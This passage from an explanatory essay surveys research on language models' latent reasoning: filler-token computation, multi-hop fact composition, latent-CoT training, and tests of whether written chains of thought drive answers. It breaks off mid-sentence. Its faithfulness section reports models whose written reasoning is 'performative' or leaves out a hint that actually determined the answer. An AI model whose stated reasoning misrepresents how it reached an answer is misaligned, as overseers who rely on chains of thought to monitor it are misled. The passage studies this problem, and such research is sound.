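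A model can have a three-minute horizon without holding a three-minute train of thought, because people spend much of their time on things that a model does in one step, such as recalling a fact. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall. But reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so requiring them to do so may lower their scores. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

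### GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 follow-up from the same project, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. The scale no longer suited this newer model, which scored at least 98% on ten of them, leaving few failures for fitting the curve. On the short-answer tasks, the fit put the 50% horizon at 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon at one minute. The curve is so flat that making a problem 150 times longer lowers the predicted success rate only from 80% to 50%.

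The follow-up added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the 50% horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes based on mathematics alone. Extrapolating the earlier trend had given about 7 minutes by 2028.

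The assumption that Astra would fail a four-day task is reasonable, but Astra's estimate depends on how many imaginary benchmarks of this kind are included. Using three instead of ten roughly doubles the estimate. GPT-5.5's estimate of three minutes is also uncertain, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The scores on individual tasks are more informative than these estimates.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
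|---|---|---|
| Looking up a chain of up to ten links | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number grid with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

Each step in a chain of lookups needs only the result of the previous step, but a sudoku solver has to keep many cells consistent at once and often has to try a value and take it back. A model that could hold only a few items without writing them down would show this pattern, succeeding on long chains and failing on crowded grids. But these benchmarks don't vary the number of items separately from the number of steps, so they aren't a proper test of capacity.

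The source of Astra's improvement isn't public. News reports have described Astra as a looped transformer, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even a factor of two could matter, because doubling the depth of the small transformers that tracked rotations nearly quadrupled the number of rotations they could follow.

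### Computing over filler tokens

Another experiment gives the model extra token positions by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every problem, so it contains no information about the solution. If it improves the answer, the improvement must come from the activations at those positions.

Earlier tests found that filler text didn't improve accuracy in models released before 2024. Greenblatt found an improvement in many later models, starting with Claude Opus 3. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, and dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect, equivalent to a time horizon about 1.3 times as long. GPT-6 Astra gained about 12 percentage points on competition mathematics from counting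 to 500. But on generated arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

Filler tokens add width to a transformer's computation. Each extra position has its own residual stream, where the model can look up a fact or work on part of the problem, and the answer position can then collect the results through the key-value cache. Filler tokens don't add depth, because a result that isn't written out can't return to a lower layer.

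Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what happens at those positions in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks with known intermediate results. These are DeepSeek's scores:

| Task | Example | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% | 24% |
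| Find a name, then a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% | 70% |
| Solve linked equations | ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, so what is 3da − 79? | 31% | 61% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, because the model had nothing to work on yet at those positions.

With ten dots after a two-fact question, the logit lens showed the first fact mostly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum of the two appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. A Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 found all three values at the same layers and positions.

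The attention patterns are consistent with this. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed as much as 16% of its attention to the question. With filler, this share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13–18% went to the filler positions, which had attended to the question.

To test whether the model uses what it stores at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the keys and values at those positions from the first question's run into the second's, leaving the text unchanged. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the second run's predictions and became the top answer in 13% of cases.

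Another experiment used pairs of two-fact questions that differed in only one fact. Copying just the 12 positions where that fact was often readable had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect.

This experiment is close to the cache-editing test proposed for the spider question. Unlike swaps at every position, it shows that the cache can carry an unwritten result from specific tokens to later ones. The model seems to read the fact from where it was stored instead of working it out again at each dot. The effect is modest, since most transplants didn't change the answer to the donor's, perhaps because the model could still recover the original fact from the question. The experiment also shows that one stored value can change while another stays the same, but the experimenters made the replacement, whereas a working memory would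 have to make it itself.

Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden results without knowing the questions. They applied the logit lens at every filler position, subtracted the average over many examples, summed the remainders and gave the 50 strongest tokens to another language model, the judge. It identified the intermediate results in 82–94% of correctly answered examples. Part of that success came from context. In a control on the two-fact task, they replaced the true numbers in DeepSeek's list with random ones, and the judge still named both true numbers 39% of the time, presumably from the names of chemical elements in the list. The linked equations contain no such clues. There, using the judge brought no improvement, but the hidden value was among the top two number tokens in 82% of cases.

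The models can also write the filler themselves. Given examples and an instruction not to reason in words, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 46% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 29% without filler, even though the counting tokens contained none of the steps for solving the equations.

When DeepSeek V3 was given filler dots, the intermediate results of the equations were spread over the dots, in the same order from lower to higher layers as in an ordinary single pass. Each result instead appeared just before the model wrote it when the model used a chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues compared the two on a single task and caution that the different patterns don't prove the algorithms differ.

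### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

Extra positions don't help if the model can't use an intermediate result once it has one. Greenblatt, cited by Brauer and colleagues, tested Gemini 3 Pro on questions that chain three real-world facts. The model answered 18% correctly without filler and 34% with 300 counting tokens, so even with filler it missed about two-thirds of the questions.

The birth-year question in *Physics of Language Models* removes the need for recall by putting all the facts in the prompt. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, names one of the first three who was born in the same year. The model must complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, but they lost most of that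 advantage when the prompt also contained 500 unrelated tokens. Larger models may well learn the skill, and Astra's perfect score on chains of ten lookups suggests that some have.

Combining facts stored in the weights is harder to study, because the facts may have appeared together in a large model's training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled for this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a workplace. The models answered questions about single facts with 97% accuracy. They scored close to zero on questions that combined two facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

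Karmim and colleagues then added training texts that combined two facts about only some of the people. With the best mixture, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to 76%. It stayed at 1–2% for everyone else, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at that level even for the people in the added texts. So the models had not learned a general way to combine facts.

The kind of text also mattered. Texts that named the friend had almost no effect on their own, while texts that left the friend unnamed raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%. A model trained on "Zinedine's friend is Thierry, who was born in May" can predict the month from the word "Thierry", so it isn't trained to predict the month without that word.

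*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers an explanation, based on an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. Some facts appeared in two-hop training questions and others only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had appeared in a two-hop training question. It never learned to answer the rest, however long it trained, even though it knew both facts.

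When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, which leaves the upper layers to look up the second fact. The upper layers haven't learned to do this unless two-hop training covered that fact, so the model can fail even though the bridge entity is present in its activations.

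To fix this, the experimenters made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and passed the activations through the stack twice. On the second pass, the model could look up the second fact using the same weights that stored it, and it answered all the kinds of two-hop question it had previously failed. Writing down the bridge entity should also solve the problem, because the word then enters at layer 1.

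The models were small and the facts were invented, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether ordinary text contains enough related facts to make special training unnecessary. But the failure matters for the comparison with the brain because, on the gating account, people need working memory most for new combinations of familiar steps. These models kept the necessary result in their activations but couldn't use it in a new combination.

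### Training models to reason without writing

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping its steps in its activations, so some researchers have designed training that does. Coconut, a 2024 design, feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input. Its training starts with written steps and replaces them with vectors, one step at a time, until no written steps remain before the answer.

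Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, dropped the feedback. (Hochreiter also co-invented the long short-term memory network.) Their method, Reasoning in Memory, appends fixed blocks of special tokens to the question and trains the model in two stages:

1. After each block, the model has to predict the next step of a written solution. A mask on attention hides the earlier written steps, so the information must come from the question and the blocks.
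2. The written steps disappear. The model now has to predict the final answer after every block, with more weight on the later ones.

The blocks are the same for every question, so the model can process them all in one pass. They are in effect filler that the model has learned to use, and like other filler, they allow more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after training on similar problems.

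| Model | Immediate answer | Coconut | Reasoning in Memory | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 23.9% | 36.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.2% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

Reasoning in Memory beat Coconut even though Coconut has more depth, because it sends each vector through all the layers again. Either these problems don't need the extra depth, or Coconut wasn't trained to use it well. Reasoning in Memory also reached the first token of the answer about 27 times as fast as written reasoning. But written reasoning was more accurate in every model, and its lead grew from 6 points in GPT-2 to 18 in the largest Llama.

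Aichberger and Hochreiter describe the blocks as working memory. Their evidence is that the activations there, nearly alike across questions before training, vary from question to question afterward. The activations would vary if the blocks stored intermediate results, but they would also vary if the model used the blocks to gradually improve a guess at the answer. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy after the second stage stayed near 43% across a wide range of block numbers and sizes, which fits gradual improvement better than a chain with one step in each block. Swapping the contents of a block between two questions, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots, would be a more direct test.

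### A store with gates

Farhan and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* that Coconut loses its earlier results because each new vector overwrites the last. They trained GPT-2 on ProsQA, a test of planning through a network of relations. Coconut's accuracy peaked at 95%, then fell to 92% in the last stage of training, when vectors had replaced all the written steps. The current vector's similarity to the first had dropped from 1 to 0.126 by the sixth pass.

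They added a separate memory vector $c$, which lasts through all the passes, and three learned gates with values between 0 and 1:

$$h'_t = (1 - f_t) \odot h_t + r_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

$$c_t = \text{LayerNorm}(c_{t-1} + w_t \odot h'_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector from the current pass, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The read gate $r_t$ controls how much of the memory joins the current vector, and the write gate $w_t$ controls how much of the combined vector enters the memory. They function much like the output and input gates in PBWM, respectively.

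Accuracy rose from 92% to 96% on ProsQA, from 31.4% to 34.0% on GSM8K, and from 10.4% to 14.0% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. With no write gate, HotpotQA accuracy fell to 8.8%. With the write gate off after the second pass, accuracy was still 13.2%, so most of the benefit came from storing information early and reading it later.

The gates are the closest match to PBWM in any of these designs, but the name of the third, the forget gate $f_t$, is misleading because it reduces the current vector $h_t$, not the memory $c$. No gate can delete a particular item from the memory. The model adds new content to the old and rescales the sum, so an early result can only fade as others are added. The memory is also a single vector, without separate stripes for different items. The model would probably do poorly on the task of replacing a letter while keeping a symbol.

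The evidence for overwriting is also weaker than it looks. Farhan and Chaudhary interpret the drop in similarity as a loss of 87% of the information, but a vector for the sixth step should differ from one for the first. Coconut's later passes can also attend to its earlier vectors, so the old results aren't necessarily lost. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that a lasting store helps, although it comes from a single training run of a model with 124 million parameters.

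### Whether the vectors contain the steps

A model trained on written solutions might carry out the same steps in its vectors, or it might find another route to the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, investigated this with CODI, a method in which one mode of a model writes out the steps and another learns to match its activations just before the answer, using six vectors in place of the text. They gave a small transformer a calculation with known intermediate results:

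$$s_t = s_{t-1}\, x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the starting value is 7 and the inputs are 3 and 4, the intermediate result is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, so the answer is 39.

On two-step problems like this one, the intermediate result was readable in all six vectors. To see where the model used it, Liang and Pan corrupted the input 3 and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the first vector recovered the right answer about 80% of the time, and restoring the second did so up to about 70% of the time. Restoring any of the other four never did, so the answer seemed to depend mainly on the first two. The last input, 4, reached the answer position without passing through the vectors.

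With three steps, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable. The model could answer without carrying out the whole chain in its vectors.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of its history a calculation needs. Suppose the next input is 10. An intermediate result of 7 gives 71, and one of 12 gives 121, and both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. After that step, it no longer matters which result the model had, so it can skip some of the earlier work. With a prime number such as 53 in place of 50, two different results merge only if the input is a multiple of that prime. Otherwise, the answer depends on the whole history. With prime numbers, accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results became harder to read from the vectors or disappeared from them.

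## Testing whether written reasoning drives the answer

A model that writes "22" before answering "39" may have needed the written number, or it may have been able to reach 39 without it. The transcript looks the same either way, so experimenters alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on that reasoning.

### Four tests of written reasoning

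Lanham and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut chains of thought short and made the model answer immediately, to test whether its answer depended on the missing part. In other trials, they removed or corrupted steps. Their results suggested that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, especially in larger models. Researchers now use four main tests.

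| Test | What the experimenter does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the chain partway and asks for the answer | Whether the model still needs the missing text | Whether the answer comes from activations or from the steps already written |
| Corruption | Makes one step wrong | Whether the answer builds on that step | Whether the model recovered the right content from other text |
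| Resampling | Has the model continue many times, with and without a step | How much the step changes the chance of an answer | Whether the answer requires a step that the model would always write anyway |
| Early decoding | Predicts the final answer from activations before the chain ends | When the activations contain the answer | Whether later text could still change it |

Early decoding leaves the text as it is, so on its own it can't show what the text does.

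### Following a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a corruption test on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly in three or more written steps, then did the following:

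1. Pick a step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain.
2. Make that step wrong and delete everything after it.
3. Have the model continue writing from the wrong step.
4. Check whether it still reaches the right answer.

In one example, someone who has 5 apples buys 3 more, and the model has written "Total = 5 + 3 = 8". The experimenters change the written step to a purchase of 7 apples and a total of 12. The model may continue with 8 as though the wrong step weren't there, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It may correct the step by pointing out that the purchase was 3 apples, not 7. Or it may continue with 12 and get the wrong answer, which they call error propagation and treat as the sign that the text is load-bearing.

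This is close to the conflict in which the text contains "ant" while "spider" is still active inside the model, but Jia and Mu didn't check whether the activations still represented 8.

Errors propagated in 27.8% of the 21,238 continuations, but the rate varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Error propagation | Self-correction | Silent bypass | Gemma's normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
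| GSM8K | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 57.9% |

The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A keyword rule sorted the clearer cases and a language model sorted the ambiguous ones. When Jia and Mu had the language model judge every recovered answer under four versions of its instructions, the share it labelled bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Error propagation doesn't have this problem because it depends on the final answer.

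Two people also labelled 500 of the continuations and agreed every time on whether an error had propagated. On BBH, they found that 40% of the supposed propagations they checked were actually bypasses, because the scoring program had misread correct answers that were words or option letters. In a random sample of 60 continuations, the human labels gave propagation rates of 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH, where the automatic labels had given 44%. The human labels therefore support the order of the benchmarks, but the 40.9% figure for BBH is probably much too high.

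### Difficulty and the type of error

The first comparison also confounded the type of error with the difficulty of the task. The experimenters changed numbers and arithmetic operations on GSM8K, but inserted false statements on MMLU and BBH, such as a confident claim that the answer is B. To separate the two factors, they ran the missing combinations. For the hard task, they used multistep arithmetic from BBH because its whole-number answers are easy to score. The table shows how often errors propagated.

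| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors from changed numbers carried through to the answer 16 times as often on the harder task as on the easier one. The size of the change hardly mattered, and even adding one to a number in multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time.

Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the statistical model explained, and the type of error for 0.8%. These percentages compare the two factors and don't measure how well difficulty predicts the outcome. The type of error matters in hard arithmetic, where changed numbers propagated more than three times as often as false statements. A changed number becomes an input to the next calculation, but the language model doesn't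 have to use a false statement beside it.

The difficulty effect also appears within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error stay the same. Propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology, where Gemma was right 93% of the time, to 53.7% on global facts.

But questions can be hard for different reasons. A question about global facts depends more on knowledge than on a long calculation, and a model that doesn't know the answer may adopt whatever answer the text gives. Across MMLU, confident claims of a wrong answer propagated 31% of the time, compared with 8.5% for contradicted premises. Text that sways a model this way affects its answer, but works more like a hint than a stored intermediate result. The arithmetic result is better evidence about working memory because the next step needs a number, and the model often took the wrong one from the text.

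Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker on all three benchmarks, followed errors more often, at rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. When only numbers were changed, propagation was about 12% on GSM8K and about 78% on multistep arithmetic. The same text can therefore affect the answer more when a model is weaker at the task. One control failed on Llama because, when the experimenters inserted a false answer to a GSM8K problem, the model usually stopped writing, as if the problem were finished.

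The third model was a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs. Its errors propagated in only 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of self-checking that comes from reinforcement learning. A simpler possible explanation is that the experimenters corrupted only the numbered solution steps, which this model writes after reasoning in a marked block. That block had probably already reached the right answer, so the low rates are weak evidence about whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

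### Where the right answer comes from after an error

If the answer stays the same after a written step is corrupted, Jia and Mu conclude that the written chain did not determine it, so they call the text on easy tasks "decorative." But corrupting one step leaves other copies of the information. In the apple problem, the number she buys, 3, is still in the question, and the model can attend to it at every token. When the model writes that the number in the problem is 3 and not 7, it must be using the question.

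The model could also use the correct steps before an error to recover from it. Errors a quarter of the way through the chain propagated 33.5% of the time, those halfway through 27.4%, and those three-quarters through 22.5%. Later errors have more correct text before them, but they also have fewer steps after them in which to spread, and propagation did rise with the number of steps remaining. The figures don't separate these two explanations.

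The model can also recover by writing new steps, in which case the text is helping it even though the corrupted step had no lasting effect. An experiment with the same model and benchmark suggests that this matters. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also corrupted one step and deleted the rest, but they made the model answer immediately. They measured how far its confidence fell:

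$$\text{loss} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the model scores the first token of the right answer above the best alternative. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B lost 61.5% of its margin on average, and two other models lost about 96%.

Gemma recovered from almost every error when it could keep writing, but lost much of its confidence when it couldn't. The comparison is rough because one experiment scored answers and the other measured confidence. Cutting the chain also removed correct later steps, which may have caused part of the loss. Still, the written reasoning mattered on a benchmark where the first experiment suggested it had little effect.

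Ye and colleagues also report that corruption did the most damage 70–85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps added little or even did harm. But in their own results for chains of 8, 12 and 16 steps, damage peaked within that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, it peaked at the last step for two of the three models.

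When later steps in a chain have less influence on the answer, the model may still be using the text. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the earlier steps may already have been enough. If a model has written every number it needs by step 6, corrupting step 7 will do little harm because the model can still read the first six. That would be a reason to think of the text as a store.

Their clearest evidence against written reasoning driving the answer comes from Gemma on PrOntoQA puzzles. Gemma got 99% of them right with an intact chain, yet corrupting and shortening the chain increased its margin by 52.5%. The written steps seem to have interfered with an answer that the model could already get from the question.

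### Answers that the activations contain early

If a model settles on an answer before it starts to reason in writing, the text can't be where it works the answer out. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each chain at many points and tried to predict the model's final multiple-choice answer in three ways:

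- **A probe**, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations.
- **A forced answer**, for which the model itself had to choose immediately.
- **A monitor**, which is another language model that read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor often couldn't identify an answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together.

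Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the chain of thought grew. A difference of zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the easier questions in MMLU-Redux and the harder ones in GPQA-Diamond was much weaker.

On an easy question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

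On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model's text began discussing Python 3, which the question had specified, and both the written answer and the probe's prediction changed. An answer present early in the activations can therefore still change while the model writes.

Much of the text on easy questions wasn't needed for the answer. When the experimenters stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they cut 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they cut 50% of the tokens while keeping 97% of the accuracy.

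Some of the hesitation in the text appears to be genuine. In DeepSeek-R1, steps that expressed reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation were less than half as common in chains where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. But the timing didn't show whether the text or the activations generally change first, because the order differed between models. On MMLU-Redux, written reconsideration tended to come after the probe had shifted in DeepSeek-R1, but before it in GPT-OSS.

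What early decoding can show about working memory depends on the task. MMLU questions mostly require recall, so an early answer probably comes straight from the weights. A question with no intermediate results can't show where a model would keep them. GPQA-Diamond questions more often require several steps, and on these the answer formed as the model wrote, at least in DeepSeek-R1.

Ordinary probes that read the activation at a single token did little better than chance. Successful probes combined activations from all the tokens so far and learned which to weight most heavily. This is more consistent with the model storing the answer at particular positions, as it could in the key-value cache, than with the answer staying active at every token. It isn't proof, because a single-token probe could also fail if the model represented the answer differently at different points.

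### Which sentences change the outcome

Resampling measures the influence of one step without adding an error. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had a model continue 50 times from each point in its own chain of thought and counted how often it reached its original answer. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

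$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, $s$. $Q(s, a)$ is the chance once the model has also written step $a$. On one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which didn't change the chance. Later it wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong and found a sign error. That step raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, or from 26 of the 50 continuations to 47, so its advantage, $Q(s, a) - V(s)$, was 0.42.

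*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) had already used resampling to measure how much individual sentences matter. One measure compares the full range of answers before and after a sentence. Another compares continuations from the sentence with continuations from alternatives that mean something different. Du and colleagues object that the first measure also counts shifts between irrelevant answers. The second becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because there are few alternatives to compare.

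Few steps had a large effect. With extended thinking mode off in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, 1.8% of steps changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Difficulty mattered here too, as nearly every response to problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, had at least one such step, while far fewer responses to the easier GSM8K problems did.

The other 98% of the text may still contribute to the answer. Suppose a model evaluates a long logical expression and always writes the value of the first bracket correctly. The answer may depend on that value, but the step has an advantage of zero because every continuation from the point just before it would contain the same value. Du and colleagues make this point and do not treat advantage as a measure of logical necessity. This matters for working memory because a perfectly reliable store of intermediate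 results would score close to zero.

The same caution applies to another finding by Du and colleagues. With thinking mode on, the right answer was likely from the first step in 61% of responses, up from 24% with it off. They interpret this as more problems being "effectively solved before the response begins". But each of the 50 continuations included the rest of a chain of thought, so a high chance at the first step shows that the model reliably solves the problem *with* writing, not that it has already solved it silently.

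### Text that leaves out a cause

Written reasoning can fail as an explanation and still drive the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish these cases by following information from the prompt $P$ to the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$. (This is Jinghan Jia, not the Renee Jia who worked with Mu.) They ask three things of a chain:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
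- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ for the information that one thing provides about another.

Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor guessed 40, and the model adopts that answer but writes a calculation that arrives at 40 without mentioning the guess. The written reasoning is incomplete because it leaves out the reason for the answer. It may still be necessary for the answer, if changing a number in the calculation would change the result. In cases where a hint like this had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged its influence 89.4% of the time and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation only 54.3%.

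Written reasoning can also have little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and in one condition added a hint that an expert disagreed. The model judged the person not to be in the wrong 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. The share of responses with at least one step that substantially changed the probability of the final answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. A chain that openly mentions the expert can still lack such a step if the hint has already settled the answer.

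Only necessity bears directly on working memory, but it is hard to measure. One method that Jia and colleagues use is to block attention from the answer to the chain and see how far the answer probabilities move:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\ \|\ p(A \mid P)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ranking the two models by $D_{\text{KL}}$ gave the opposite order from ranking them by their tendency to acknowledge hints. Jia and colleagues therefore consider it unreliable on its own and prefer measures based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each token.

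Blocking attention also has a drawback for comparing text with activations, because it cuts the answer off from both the written words and everything else the cache holds at those positions. Models can keep unwritten results in the cache even when the tokens there are only dots, so an effect would show that something at the chain's positions matters, but not that the words do. The sufficiency test avoids this problem by having a separate model read the chain and try to predict the answer from the words alone. This shows what the text contains, but not whether the original model used it.

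### Removing the J-space with and without written steps

Most of these experiments disturb the text, so the model can still compensate through its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the reverse experiment, which disturbs the activations and lets the model compensate through text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space content from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it solved GSM8K problems, either by answering directly or by writing out the steps first. At every token, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors from the residual stream across a range of layers.

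The ablation damaged direct answers far more than answers with written steps. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing out steps lets the model store in the text what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

The comparison is strong because both conditions use the same problems and the same ablation. If the text merely accompanied a calculation done entirely in the J-space, removing the J-space should have done similar damage whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning clearly makes the model less dependent on J-space content. It is less certain, for several reasons, that it does so by taking over storage.

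The ablation partly protected the written condition. Gurnee and colleagues spared any token among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, to avoid deleting words the model was about to output. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the intermediate results are 21 and 42. When the model writes its steps, "42" is a likely next token just before the model writes it, so the ablation spares it. When the model answers directly, 42 is only a step on the way to 49 and is less likely to be spared. This protection can't be the whole explanation, because after writing "42" the model still has to use it at later tokens, where the ablation may no longer spare it.

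Writing also breaks the problem into easier pieces. Adding 7 to a written 42 may be more like the simple tasks the model could still do after ablation than like the two-hop questions it couldn't. If so, writing helps partly because the model needs to do fewer steps at a time without writing, and not only because it stores the results.

A result that survives the ablation also didn't necessarily pass through the written text. The ablation left most of the activations outside the J-space in place, and attention could have retrieved the 42 from those at an earlier token. The swap experiments make this less likely, because intermediate results had little effect on two-hop answers when the J-space was held fixed, but those experiments didn't involve written steps.

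GSM8K is also the benchmark on which corrupting a written step almost never changed Gemma's final answer. That makes the text seem unnecessary, even though the ablation made the J-space seem unnecessary once there was text. The two tests used different models, but both results make sense if a reasoning model can get an intermediate result from more than one place. Damaging one copy then does little harm as long as the model can read another copy or recompute the result.

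Damaging the J-space and the written steps together would better test the storage explanation. An experimenter could ablate the J-space while the model writes its steps, then change the written "42" to "52". If the text has taken over storage, the final answer should become 59 more often than after the same change with the J-space intact. If the model still answers 49, it must have recomputed the 42 or carried it in some other part of its activations. Replacing the written steps with filler of equal length would show how much of the protection comes from the extra token positions alone.

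## Identifying what is selected and what reward trains

In PBWM, the basal ganglia try out different ways of gating and keep the ones that lead to reward. A language model can store intermediate results in its activations and in its text, but a counterpart of prefrontal working memory also needs a mechanism that learns what to store and use. To find that mechanism, we have to know what varies between a model's attempts at a problem and what the reward then changes.

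### One reward, two tokens

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, use a standard form of reinforcement learning on final answers, with several responses to each problem. A response's advantage, $A$, is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, $\theta$, in this direction:

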